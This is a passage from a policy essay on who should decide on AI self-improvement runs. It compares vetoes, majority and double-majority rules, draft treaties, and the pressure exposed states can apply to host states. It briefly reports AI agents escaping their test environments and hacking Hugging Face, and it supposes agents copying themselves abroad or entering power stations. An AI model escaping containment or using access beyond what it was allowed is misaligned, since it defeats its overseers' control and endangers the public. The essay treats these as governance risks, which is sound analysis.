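| 90% | 81% | 59% | 12% | Almost zero |

With 193 states, each would have to agree about 99.6% of the time for a 50% chance of unanimity. If a missing reply counts as a refusal, a state can also refuse by accident, and a ministry that overlooks one letter in 20 belongs in the 95% row.

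These figures assume that states decide independently, so they probably understate how often all states would agree. Governments read the same evidence and follow their allies. Suppose half of all proposed runs are well prepared and half are badly prepared, and each state agrees to 99.9% of the first group and 90% of the second. The average state then agrees to about 95% of runs. Because most refusals are of badly prepared runs, all 193 states agree to about 41% of runs, instead of the 0.005% expected if they decided independently.

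The assumption also leaves out two things that make unanimity harder. First, a hostile rival does not agree 99% of the time, and if one state accepts only one run in ten, at most one run in ten can get unanimous approval. Second, states watch each other, so once 192 have agreed, the last one knows how much its consent is worth and has more reason to hold out. The table is therefore a poor forecast, but it shows how much harder unanimity is to reach as a group grows.

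A state with a veto can also trade its consent for something unrelated. Sweden's application to join NATO, the Western military alliance, needed the agreement of every member. Turkey's parliament did not approve it until January 2024, and within days the US government approved a sale of F-16 fighter jets to Turkey worth about $23 billion. Sweden joined that March, nearly 22 months after it applied. NATO did reach a decision, but the jets had little to do with whether Sweden would be a good member. A state exposed to AI risk could likewise drop its concerns about a shutdown test in return for weapons, which would leave its neighbours no safer.

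Outsiders sometimes bribe a veto holder to block a decision. From 1652, a single deputy could end a session of the Polish-Lithuanian parliament and cancel everything it had agreed. Foreign powers bribed deputies to do this, and in the 30-year reign of Augustus III only one session passed any laws. If each of the 193 UN member states could veto a training run, a company or government that wanted to delay a competitor's would need to find only one state willing to do so.

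A country with its own veto could delay a rival without bribing anyone. If an American self-improvement run required China's consent, Beijing could hold it up for a year, citing doubts about the safeguards. Washington could do the same to a Chinese run. Those doubts might be justified, which would make it harder to tell whether a refusal was honest. Each government would suspect the other of bad faith, and both would have a reason to leave the treaty.

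States that ignored the veto would gain on those that obeyed it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If only the United States and China paused, the next developer would probably take a couple of years to catch up. A veto could therefore leave exposed states worse off, because it would stop only the host states that respect treaties.

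This last problem affects every binding limit, including a delay imposed by majority vote. But lone objectors and states that sell their consent are much worse problems under a veto, because nobody can outvote or replace the state that refuses.

### Buchanan and Tullock on the cost of agreement

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock set out a way to weigh these problems against the protection a veto gives. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, a chapter of their 1962 book *The Calculus of Consent*, they asked how many members a rational person would require to agree before a group acts. That person faces external costs, which are the harm that other people's decisions may do to them, and decision-making costs, which are the time and bargaining it takes to reach agreement.

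External costs are highest when any member can act for the whole group. Buchanan and Tullock imagine a town where any resident can order road repairs at taxpayers' expense. Residents order repairs to their own streets because their neighbours pay most of the bill, so the town spends far too much on roads. As more people have to agree, fewer harmful decisions get through. When everyone has to agree, the expected external cost is zero, since nobody willingly accepts a decision that harms them.

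Decision-making costs rise as more people have to agree, slowly at first and then steeply. When a proposal needs only some of the members, the others can turn to someone else if one asks for too much. Under unanimity, each member has a monopoly over consent that the group needs, and the most stubborn member gets the best terms. Buchanan and Tullock also count the lost benefits of agreements that never happen, and they think the total could approach infinity in a large group. The best rule minimizes the sum of these decision-making costs and the costs that members bear from decisions made without their consent.

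The table uses invented figures, in billions of dollars, to show how a single state might choose.

| Share of states that must agree | Cost of being overruled | Cost of reaching a decision | Total | Total if being overruled costs 10 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just over half | 40 | 5 | 45 | 405 |
| Two-thirds | 20 | 10 | 30 | 210 |
| Nine-tenths | 5 | 40 | 45 | 90 |
| All | 0 | 300 | 300 | 300 |

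Two-thirds is the best rule in the ordinary case, and nine-tenths is best if being overruled does ten times as much harm. If it does 100 times as much, unanimity is best, with a total burden of 300 compared with 540 for nine-tenths. Buchanan and Tullock reach the same conclusion about decisions that could do someone severe damage. Their example is a zoning board that may need nearly all the neighbours to agree before it changes the permitted use of a plot of land.

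Supporters of a veto can therefore use this theory too, since few things would do more damage than an AI catastrophe. But the zero in the bottom row holds only if everyone obeys the rule. If a developer outside the treaty takes the same risk, unanimity doesn't remove the external cost. The cost of reaching a decision could also grow with the stakes, because it includes the medicines and other benefits lost while governments bargain.

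Another chapter, *The Rule of Unanimity*, concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching a decision took negligible time and effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making* considers the opposite extreme, in which one person decides for everyone. This takes the least time and effort, but it exposes everyone else to that person's choices. AI self-improvement today is not far from this extreme, because a few companies decide quickly and exposed states bear part of the risk.

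The theory also leaves open which decision should need broad agreement. An exposed state fears the training run and wants nearly everyone to agree before it begins, while a host state fears an order to stop and wants nearly everyone to agree before the body can give one. Both want protection from harm from other states' decisions. A treaty must therefore specify what happens if a vote fails, which can matter more than the size of the required majority.

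### Consensus at the Conference on Disarmament

The Conference on Disarmament, a body of 65 states in Geneva, decides everything by consensus, so any member can block a decision. In 1996, it finished negotiating a treaty to ban all nuclear tests, but India blocked the text's adoption. Australia took the treaty to the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough, and states adopted it by 158 votes to 3. By 2025, the conference had not negotiated another treaty.

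The Conference on Disarmament came close to starting negotiations in May 2009, when its members agreed on a programme of work that included talks on a ban on producing plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons. Pakistan joined the consensus but then blocked the procedural decisions needed to start, because it feared that a ban on new production would leave India with a permanently larger stockpile. The consensus rule covers procedure as well as treaties, so Pakistan could stop the talks before anyone had drafted a text.

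The consensus rule was probably not the only obstacle, since some other nuclear powers may have been content to let Pakistan take the blame. Moving the test ban out of the conference did not bring it into force, either. It needs ratification by 44 named states, and in 2025 nine of those ratifications were still missing, including those of the United States and China. Almost every country has nevertheless stopped testing.

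The deadlock over weapons material protected the states that wanted to keep producing it. A consensus rule in an AI treaty would likewise protect the states that wanted to continue their research, if the treaty allowed research until everyone agreed to restrict it. States exposed to the risk would gain a veto only if the research needed everyone's consent to begin.

### When anyone can go ahead

Leaving each developer or host state to decide alone has a similar flaw. Many people could have released wild rabbits in Australia in the mid-nineteenth century, and it took only one to do so. Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner, imported about a dozen in 1859, thinking that a few rabbits could do little harm. They multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

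*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses this story to illustrate a general problem. Suppose several people can each take a step that would affect everyone. They all want what is best for everyone, but their estimates of the step's value contain random errors. If the step is in fact harmful, it will still happen as soon as one person overestimates its value by enough. The outcome therefore depends on the most optimistic estimate, which tends to be higher when more people are involved.

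If each of *N* developers has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a dangerous step safe, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, even if none of them is reckless or selfish. With a 10% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%, for five developers and about 88% for 20.

A group could reduce the danger by requiring more than one developer to judge the step safe. The table assumes five independent judges, each with a 10% chance of mistaking a dangerous step for a safe one and the same chance of making the opposite mistake.

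| Votes needed to go ahead | Chance that a dangerous step goes ahead | Chance that the group blocks a safe step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.05% | 8% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The last row has the reverse of the first row's problem. Bostrom and colleagues call it spoiling, and their main real example is the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. A member may do so out of self-interest or because it sincerely misjudges what is best for everyone. Spoiling would be far more common if 193 countries each had a veto. If each had only a 1% chance of wrongly thinking a safe run dangerous, at least one would block it about 86% of the time.

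The argument therefore supports a collective check, but not a veto for each state. If 193 states judged independently and with reasonable accuracy, a two-thirds majority would almost never approve dangerous work or block useful work. Requiring unanimity would add almost no safety and would block nearly all useful work.

A small expert panel might need a stricter rule, however, because letting a catastrophe happen is much worse than blocking a safe step. Suppose it is 1,000 times worse, and dangerous and safe steps are equally common. For each pair of one dangerous and one safe step, the expected loss equals 8.6 blocked safe steps if approval takes three of the five votes, 0.54 if it takes four and 0.42 if it takes all five. Requiring unanimity could therefore be worth the delay on a panel of five good judges, though not among 193 states.

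Real judges would make some of the same mistakes. If all five relied on the same faulty shutdown test, five votes would be no better than one. Voting also works only if the judges are right more often than wrong, and a government that knows little about AI may not be. Confidential review by the exposed states' own experts would help with both problems, particularly if the experts ran different tests.

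Bostrom and colleagues also consider ways to avoid the curse without a vote. People could share their evidence, though they might still disagree, and some evidence is dangerous to share. They could also be more cautious, knowing that others have the same choice. In one version of the model, two people should each act only if the step's apparent benefit is more than about half the typical error in their estimates. With four people, the apparent benefit should exceed the full typical error. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed* similarly argues that people who allow for their own mistakes are less likely to suffer from the curse. But a company that expects to make billions by going first has little reason to be this cautious.

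*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* replies that the historical record does not support the warning against acting alone, and that Bostrom and colleagues concede this. Many valuable discoveries came from people who ignored the majority. But history is a poor guide to mistakes that nobody would survive, because we can only study it if no such mistake has happened.

### Voting rules short of a veto

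The hypothetical developer wants to hand most of its research to AI systems in April. A small country wants it to wait three months while outside evaluators check whether the developer could shut down copies of those systems on foreign computers. Suppose a body of 193 states votes on the delay, with 110 in favor, 50 against and 33 abstaining. The supporters have 40% of the world's population, and the opponents, which include the United States, China and India, have 50%.

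The table shows the result under four rules. In the middle column, the handover may start unless the body votes for a delay. In the last column, the handover needs the body's approval, and only states that opposed the delay are assumed to vote for approval.

| Rule | Handover may start unless the body delays it | Handover must wait for approval |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes cast | Delayed, by 110 votes to 50 | Cannot start |
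| Two-thirds of all members | Starts, because a delay needs 129 votes | Cannot start |
| Majority of states and of population | Starts, because supporters have only 40% of the population | Cannot start, because only 50 states approve |
| Board of 35 states | Starts, by 18 votes to 17 | Starts, by 18 votes to 17 |

Under a two-thirds majority rule, no state can block a decision alone. A single state also can't demand much in return for its vote, because another state's vote would do just as well. The result depends heavily on whether abstentions count, as the first two rows show. With one vote for each country, the 129 least populous UN members, which together have less than a tenth of the world's people, could stop research that most people wanted to continue. The United States would be unlikely to join a body in which it could lose such a vote.

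A double majority, of both states and people, deals with the objection about population. The Council of the European Union uses one for most laws, which need the support of 55% of member states representing 65% of the EU's population. Blocking a law takes at least four states, so three large ones can't do it alone. A world body would need a similar safeguard, since China, India and the United States together have nearly 40% of the world's population.

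In the example, neither side can win under a double majority, because the delay's supporters have too little of the population and its opponents have too few states. The outcome therefore depends on what the treaty allows when a vote fails. India could end the deadlock by changing sides, which would give the supporters 111 states and about 58% of the population. It could therefore bargain almost as hard as a state with a veto, at least in a close vote.

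A smaller board could meet often and get to know the subject. The Board of Governors of the IAEA, the UN's nuclear body, has 35 members. The outgoing board designates 13, mainly for their advanced nuclear technology, and the full membership elects the other 22 with regional balance in mind. No member has a veto. Most decisions need a simple majority of those voting, though the budget needs two-thirds. In June 2025, the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, although Russia and China voted against.

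Suppose an AI board gives 13 seats to the countries most advanced in AI, and two of them vote for the delay while 11 vote against it. The other 22 members are elected, and they support it by 15 to seven. The delay fails by 17 votes to 18, but it would have passed if two opponents had abstained. States exposed to the risk would therefore have to pay close attention to how the board fills its seats.

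Votes on a board would also be valuable enough to buy, even though majority rule makes each one worth less than a veto. The economists Ilyana Kuziemko and Eric Werker found in 2006 that US aid to a developing country rises by about 59% while it holds a temporary seat on the Security Council, where it has a vote but no veto.

### Objections that force a reply or a delay

A rule could also let objections slow the host state without overruling it. If 20 states objected to the handover, the host state would have to answer them in writing. If 65 objected, it would also have to wait 45 days, but only once for each plan. The 110 states that want a three-month delay would therefore get a written reply and half the delay they want. The handover could then start even if all 110 still objected.

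The European Union has a procedure of this kind. National parliaments have eight weeks to object to a draft law on the ground that member states could handle the matter better themselves. If the objections reach a third of the available votes, the European Commission must normally review the draft and explain why it will keep, change or withdraw it. Parliaments had reached that threshold three times by 2025. In 2012 the Commission withdrew a draft about the right to strike, though it rejected the parliaments' legal objection. It kept the other two.

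This record suggests that such a rule would change some plans, though probably not those a host state cared about most. A rival could still use the rule to hold back a competitor, but only for 45 days and only if it persuaded 64 other states to join it. Requiring an objecting state to accept the same delay for its own developers would further discourage such tactics. Similarly, the Rotterdam Convention requires a country that refuses a chemical to refuse it from every source.

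The host state would keep the final decision, as it would under any duty to answer in writing. The delay might give evaluators time to find a fault in the shutdown procedure, but the rule would not require the host state to fix it.

### A veto over the most dangerous steps

A treaty could combine a weak rule for ordinary research with a veto over a few steps that could lead to disaster. The veto might cover letting research agents copy themselves to computers outside the developer's control, or starting a large training run with no tested way to stop it. It would not cover the April handover, but any one state could use it to block the developer from later letting its agents copy themselves abroad.

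Buchanan and Tullock's reasoning supports a stricter rule for such cases, because a country that is overruled could suffer severe damage. A deadlock would also do less harm, since the developer could continue most of its work. The veto would be almost a ban, because 193 governments would rarely all agree. Many of them might welcome that. Even rival countries might accept it if it applied to both, because each would fear the other's uncontrolled agents at least as much as its own.

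If governments wanted to allow occasional exceptions, they could give the veto to groups of states. If each of the UN's five regional groups had a veto and a 95% chance of agreeing, an exception would be approved about 77% of the time, compared with 0.005% if 193 states each had a veto and the same chance of agreeing. A small country that objected would then have to persuade its group to use the veto.

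The argument would also shift to what belongs on the list. If additions needed consensus, they could stall, as the listing of chrysotile asbestos has. If each exposed state could add whatever it liked, it would in effect have a general veto. An independent technical panel could propose additions and a two-thirds majority could approve them, but host states would have to agree to this procedure when they joined.

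### Who would decide under three proposals

The most detailed draft treaty on the subject comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt development of artificial superintelligence. MIRI defines superintelligence as AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would be governed by an Executive Council that starts with only the United States and China. New policies would need every member's consent, and each member could also veto decisions by the technical body that runs the system from day to day.

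The draft would prohibit training runs that use more than 10²⁴ operations, a limit that some models had already exceeded in 2025. A run that used between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either could refuse. The head of the technical body could tighten the limits at once if the body judged that waiting would be dangerous. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

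Other countries could raise concerns, and the country in question would have to respond within five days. They could also ask for an inspection, but either the United States or China could block it, even an inspection of its own territory. The council could invite selected countries to its debates and show them sensitive information. They could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them. All parties could attend a review conference every three years, but amendments would still need the council's consensus to take effect.

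The developer's July training run would almost certainly exceed the limit, so it would be illegal even if no exposed state objected. The 110 states that wanted a delay would get more than they had asked for, without a vote. But if the council later decided to raise the limit, those states could not stop the increase. A deadlock between the two powers would normally keep the existing ban in place, although it could also prevent a permanent tightening.

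The 2026 conference version of *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* defends the small council by arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China, and that fewer members can change the rules more quickly. The council could expand to include other states with significant power or influence over AI. A small council is also more likely to agree. If two members each independently agree to 95% of proposals, both agree to about 90%. But these members are the two main rivals, and each would have the kind of veto that critics fear a rival would misuse. The draft can work despite these vetoes because its main aim is to stop dangerous research, and a refusal usually does so.

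*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Canadian think tank Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), proposes a more inclusive arrangement in which states would first agree on broad aims and then add detailed protocols. Under a protocol on public safety, a scientific commission would assess the risk of different AI systems, and a political council would decide how much risk to accept.

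AI systems would fall into four levels of risk. Those with negligible risk would need no international rules, and those with manageable risk would need a licence that met global standards. At the third level, where governments considered the risk tolerable, only an international joint laboratory could develop systems. Nobody could develop the most dangerous systems until better safeguards existed. If scientists disagreed about a system's risk, decisions would follow the most cautious of the reasonable estimates.

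Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a "legitimate and globally representative process" for decisions about global risks. They give the council power over the risk levels, enforcement and amendments to the protocol, but do not specify which states would belong to it or what majority it would need. If the council decided by consensus, a host state with a seat could keep its developer's work out of the prohibited group, whereas the 110 supporters of the delay could win if the council needed only two-thirds of votes cast. The commission's scientific advice would inform the council's decision but would not determine which states make it.

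Chesterman (2021), in *Weapons of Mass Disruption*, proposes an International Artificial Intelligence Agency modelled on the IAEA. It would set safety standards, coordinate the response to emergencies and help enforce a few prohibitions, including one on AI that people could not control or contain. States would periodically review progress and decide whether research needed further limits. The agency would not approve each training run, so it would deal with the April handover only if the handover threatened to break one of those prohibitions.

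Chesterman believes the IAEA has been more effective because it gives continuing oversight to its Board of Governors, which meets five times a year, instead of to the annual conference of all members. He would involve companies, academics and activists, but thinks an agency with real power must rest on the authority of states. He calls the privileges of powerful states one of the "trickiest aspects of international institution-building", but does not give a voting rule or say how many seats the leading AI countries would have.

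If the new agency copied the IAEA's voting rules as well, no state would have a veto, and the United States or China could be outvoted. But most exposed states would not be on the board at any given time and would have to rely on the members elected from their region to raise their concerns.

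## How exposed states could gain a say when the host state refuses

These voting rules help an exposed state only if the host states accept them, and the United States has told the UN that it rejects global control of AI. Other countries can keep asking for a say, and they can also use what host states need from them, such as chip-making machines, data centre sites and customers, to put pressure on those that refuse.

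### What governments have asked for

On 21 September 2026, the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, and the Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a joint appeal, published by the office of the President of the Republic of Finland as *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). They want companies to test models before deployment and give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They want governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also call on UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Støre compared the proposed institution to the IAEA, according to Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026).

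Shared incident reports would give exposed states information, and a meeting of states could become a form of consultation, but both would come late. Reports would arrive only after an incident, and states would meet only after a developer had crossed the threshold. The text does not require the developer to wait while they talk. The testing requirement has a similar gap, because a test timed for the public release would miss the months when only staff use a model, unless internal use counts as deployment.

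The leaders did not ask for a right of consent, a veto or a pause. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* points out that they did not explicitly suggest AI should slow down either. The appeal is not binding and sets no thresholds, so governments would still have to negotiate the details, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The modest wording probably made it easier for countries as different as Kenya, Kazakhstan and Germany to sign.

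The appeal launched with 22 signatories, from 20 countries and the European Commission. A day later Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, and by 24 September AI Safety Connect put the number of heads of state and government at more than 27. The United States, China, Britain and France were not among the original signatories. Britain has since moved closer to the group, at least in general terms. The Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 12 November, includes cooperation on international governance.

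Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, had gone further a week before the appeal. In an open letter, he wrote that no company should be able to decide by itself "which risks the world must accept", and that states hosting the leading companies have a particular obligation to hold them to account, according to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026). *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026) reports that Türk also urged countries to press companies to limit self-improvement immediately, until research has made it safe. His case rests on human rights, so it supports strict regulation by the host state more directly than a say for foreign governments.

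In their statement of 24 September, the civil society groups asked governments to open negotiations at once and to turn the companies' own thresholds into a common one that independent experts verify. Under their plan, an authority would require developers to show that their most capable systems meet safety requirements, even if only their own staff use them. This would close the gap in the leaders' testing requirement. Brakel, who directs policy at the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, adds that countries should invest in hardware that could verify a future deal between the United States and China. Exposed states could do this without anyone's permission, and it would weaken the excuse that nobody can check whether a rival is keeping its promises.

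### How the host states replied

On 23 September, France used its presidency of the UN Security Council to hold the Council's first meeting specifically on safety risks from increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). Liberia's ambassador warned that hesitating now could lead to catastrophe later. The British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 in 2027, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026).

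The United States replied by rejecting much more than a veto. Michael Kratsios, the White House adviser, told the Council that dialogue there "cannot be allowed to drift towards global governance", according to Anews. He saw no reason to pause development or to constrain it with new global structures. President Trump had told the General Assembly a day earlier that his government would encourage AI, "not rein it in", Arab News reports. But these objections are to global bodies, and leave room for agreements between the United States and individual countries.

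China's ambassador, Fu Cong, wanted every country to be free to choose its own AI technology. He criticized countries that form cliques and seek "digital hegemony", and he promoted open-source models, which anyone can download and run. China is also friendlier to international rules than the United States, and in 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. But access to Chinese models doesn't give other countries a say over Chinese research. Open release could also make exposed states less safe, because nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have copied it. An exposed state could test how far China's support goes by asking for advance notice of Chinese training runs.

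The Security Council could order both countries to give such notice, since its decisions can bind every UN member, but either country could veto the order.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

Before Trump met Chinese leader Xi Jinping in Washington on 24 September, their governments discussed notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security, according to Arab News. The United States announced a channel for these notifications after the meeting. The Center on International Cooperation calls it a narrow deal.

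It gives exposed states no rights. Only two governments exchange messages, and the messages cover incidents rather than plans. An event like the Medicare break-in, which Australian officials at first rated low impact, might not be serious enough to report even if it happened in one of the two countries. Exposed states could still benefit indirectly, because a war between the two governments would harm everyone. If a Chinese AI agent got into American power stations by accident, a quick message from Beijing might stop Washington from treating it as an attack.

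An arrangement between two rivals can also expand to include other countries. In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give each other at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches. In 2002, many more countries adopted the Hague Code of Conduct, under which members tell one another about missile and space launches in advance. Most of its more than 140 members have no long-range missiles but still receive notice of planned launches, as exposed states would like to receive notice of training runs. But the wider arrangement took 14 years, it is not legally binding, and China has not joined.

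### A divided General Assembly

Exposed states have enough votes to outvote a host state in the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. In February 2026, the Assembly approved a 40-member scientific panel on AI despite strong American objections, as the Associated Press' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports. The vote was 117 to two, according to Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel*. The panel has already described how OpenAI's agents escaped their test environments in July and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. This gives a small country an expert account it could not have produced itself, but the panel has no power to demand a company's internal data.

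The Assembly has also set up a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which will meet in New York in 2027. Its co-chairs will consult governments on "common understandings" about priorities. CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue* reports that an earlier draft provided for negotiations on a declaration, so governments settled for something weaker.

A vote in late November showed how little exposed states agree among themselves. The Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions, approved a Russian draft resolution by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions according to the UN press release cited in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), although Russian outlets give 42. The draft affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI and supports the panel and the dialogue. The Russian state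 outlet Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026) reports that it also opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolize AI and calls for wider access for developing nations.

The text is mainly about who gets to use AI, so it would not entitle anyone to be told about a training run. The full Assembly is due to vote on it in December 2026. Even if it passes, it will only be a recommendation.

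Brazil, Egypt, India and China were among those in favour of the draft, according to Nakanune.ru's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026). Ireland, speaking for the European Union, complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN digital policy process before the substantive talks had begun. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Norway voted against the draft two months after helping to launch the leaders' appeal. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to participate properly in the next dialogue.

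Cuba argued that developing countries need a meaningful role both in using AI and in setting the rules for it. A coalition seeking a say over AI self-improvement would have to take both demands seriously. For example, it could ask host states to give advance notice and to pay for evaluators from poorer regions, who would otherwise struggle to use the notice.

### What exposed states can withhold

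The table compares five ways to put pressure on a host state that refuses.

| Means of pressure | Who holds it | How soon it has an effect | Likely retaliation | What it might win |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips and chip-making machines | The Netherlands, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan | Months for chips, years for machines | Loss of parts, trade or military protection | Information, perhaps consultation |
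| Data centre sites | Countries with spare land and electricity | Before construction, or when the power goes off | The developer builds elsewhere | Inspection, and a halt at that site only |
| Access to customers | Mainly the European Union | Weeks under existing law, years for a new law | Tariffs, loss of AI services | Information |
| Joint penalties | A large coalition of middle powers | Years to form | A trade war or worse | Consultation, possibly a halt |
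| An advisory opinion | A majority in the General Assembly | About two years | Little | A legal basis for notice and consultation |

### Chips and the machines that make them

The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips, and the German company Zeiss makes the mirrors for those machines. TSMC of Taiwan produces most of these chips, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory that AI chips need. If these suppliers stopped selling to American customers, the United States could not fully replace them for years.

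The research would continue in the meantime, because the chips already in data centres would keep working. Suppose the hypothetical developer has 1 million chips in January and expects 100,000 more each month. If deliveries stopped at once, it would have 1 million in July instead of 1.6 million. It could still hand its research to AI systems in April, and it could start the main training run in July if 1 million chips were enough. A ban on lithography machines alone would take even longer to have an effect, since chip factories could keep using the machines they own.

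An essay from the research group Forethought discusses how middle powers could use such leverage. Its author, who lives in Britain, argues that the United States needs Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to stay ahead of China, so these countries should help it and insist on access to the best AI systems in return. If the United States refuses, they should be ready to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead, which the author admits is far outside mainstream policy. A later step would be to install remote "kill switches" on American data centres, so that allies could destroy the data centres if the United States cut off access.

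This plan is meant to keep middle powers rich and independent, and a threat to supply China may suit that aim. The threat is much less suitable for an exposed state that fears AI self-improvement, because carrying it out would speed up the same research in another country. The essay acknowledges that a world with more strong powers could see more wars and more racing to build dangerous technology. If suppliers refused both host states, they would avoid helping one overtake the other, but they would lose their two largest customers for a benefit shared by the whole world.

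The United States could also retaliate forcefully. An ASML subsidiary in San Diego makes the light source for the company's most advanced machines, so Washington could stop their production. Taiwan buys most of its weapons from the United States, and Japan and South Korea rely on American troops. The countries with the most control over the chip supply therefore have a lot to lose from a dispute with the United States. They have less to withhold from China, because the Netherlands has never allowed ASML to sell the most advanced machines there.

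China has its own ways to retaliate. On 30 September 2025, the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, because it feared the company's technology would leave the country. Within days China banned exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, and carmakers around the world began to run short of simple chips. The Dutch government suspended its order on 19 November.

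Withholding supplies can also work against the United States. In October 2025, China announced much tighter controls on rare earths, metals that factories need for magnets and electronics. Within about three weeks, Washington had agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its export restrictions to many more Chinese companies, and China suspended its new controls in return. But China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths and can survive a trade war with the United States, a combination of advantages that no exposed state has.

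A supplier's threat is more believable when the demand is small. Suppose cutting off chips would cost the host state $100 billion and the suppliers $30 billion. The host state would rather give advance notice, at a cost of perhaps $1 billion, than lose its chips, but it would not accept a halt that cost $200 billion. Even if asked only for notice, it might doubt that the suppliers would give up $30 billion. The suppliers would have a better chance if they asked for notice while negotiating something the host state already wanted, such as a new joint policy on exports to China.

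### Sites for data centres

A government can bargain over a data centre it has the power to refuse. Forethought suggests that middle powers offer secure data centres in return for guaranteed access to frontier models, and an exposed state could ask for inspections instead of access. OpenAI announced plans for data centres in Norway and the United Arab Emirates in 2025, and leaders of both countries signed the appeal of September 2026.

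The developer agrees to such conditions because it wants the site, so they are less likely than an export ban to start a trade dispute. If the developer broke its word, the government could quickly switch off the site's power. But the developer could move its most sensitive work home and use the foreign site only to serve customers. Conditions would be more effective if several countries set the same ones, because a developer could not then use one country's easier terms to bargain with another.

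### Access to the European market

The European Union's AI Act applies to any company that sells a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever the company is based. If the model is among the most powerful, the company must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents, test such models and, if necessary, order a company to withdraw one from the market. It can impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, lists loss of control among the risks to assess.

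The EU's AI Act is harder to apply to a model that its developer never releases. The Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts a company's own model used only for internal processes, unless the model is essential to a product or service for others or affects people's rights. Commission lawyers could argue that a model which writes most of a company's code is essential to what the company sells, but a court might well apply the research exclusion instead.

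If the hypothetical developer wants European customers, it must tell the Commission once it knows that the July run will pass the AI Act's compute threshold. The Commission could then ask how the company had assessed the model's risks. This would give the EU some information at a useful time, but probably none about the April handover. Countries outside the EU would have no right to see the information.

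Europe could change the law to make companies disclose their internal models before selling anything in the EU. That would take time. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it did not enter into force until August 2024. Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, thinks governments should begin with the laws they have. He argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a global treaty would take years, while governments could hold the companies liable now by consistently applying European rules and laws against hacking. He is probably right about break-ins that violate a hacking law, but a company that hands its research to AI systems without incident has broken none of those laws.

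What the EU could ask of a developer depends partly on how much the developer would lose by refusing. A developer with annual sales of $50 billion would risk a fine of up to $1.5 billion. If it earned a fifth of its sales in Europe, leaving the market would cost it $10 billion a year. The threat of losing either sum might persuade it to share a risk assessment, but not to give up a training run that it expected to earn $100 billion. If the developer left, European businesses would also lose tools they had come to rely on. Forethought sees widespread use of American AI as protection for a country, because the companies would lose more revenue by cutting it off, but such reliance also makes a ban more damaging to the country itself.

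The United States can retaliate quickly. On 27 June 2025, President Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its tax on large technology companies, and two days later Canada announced that it would end the tax. That December, less than three weeks after the EU fined the social network X €120 million, the United States barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who championed the EU's digital rules, from entering the country. The EU has a much larger market than Canada, but it also exports far more goods to the United States than it imports from there.

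### A coalition with penalties for outsiders

One proposed treaty for middle powers assumes that neither the United States nor China will cooperate at first. Its members would stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and would restrict imports of AI services from them. They would agree in advance which kinds of research were too dangerous. If an outsider pursued such research, all members would impose the same penalty at the same time, starting with tighter export controls and escalating to sanctions, embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. An outsider could avoid the penalties by joining a verification system.

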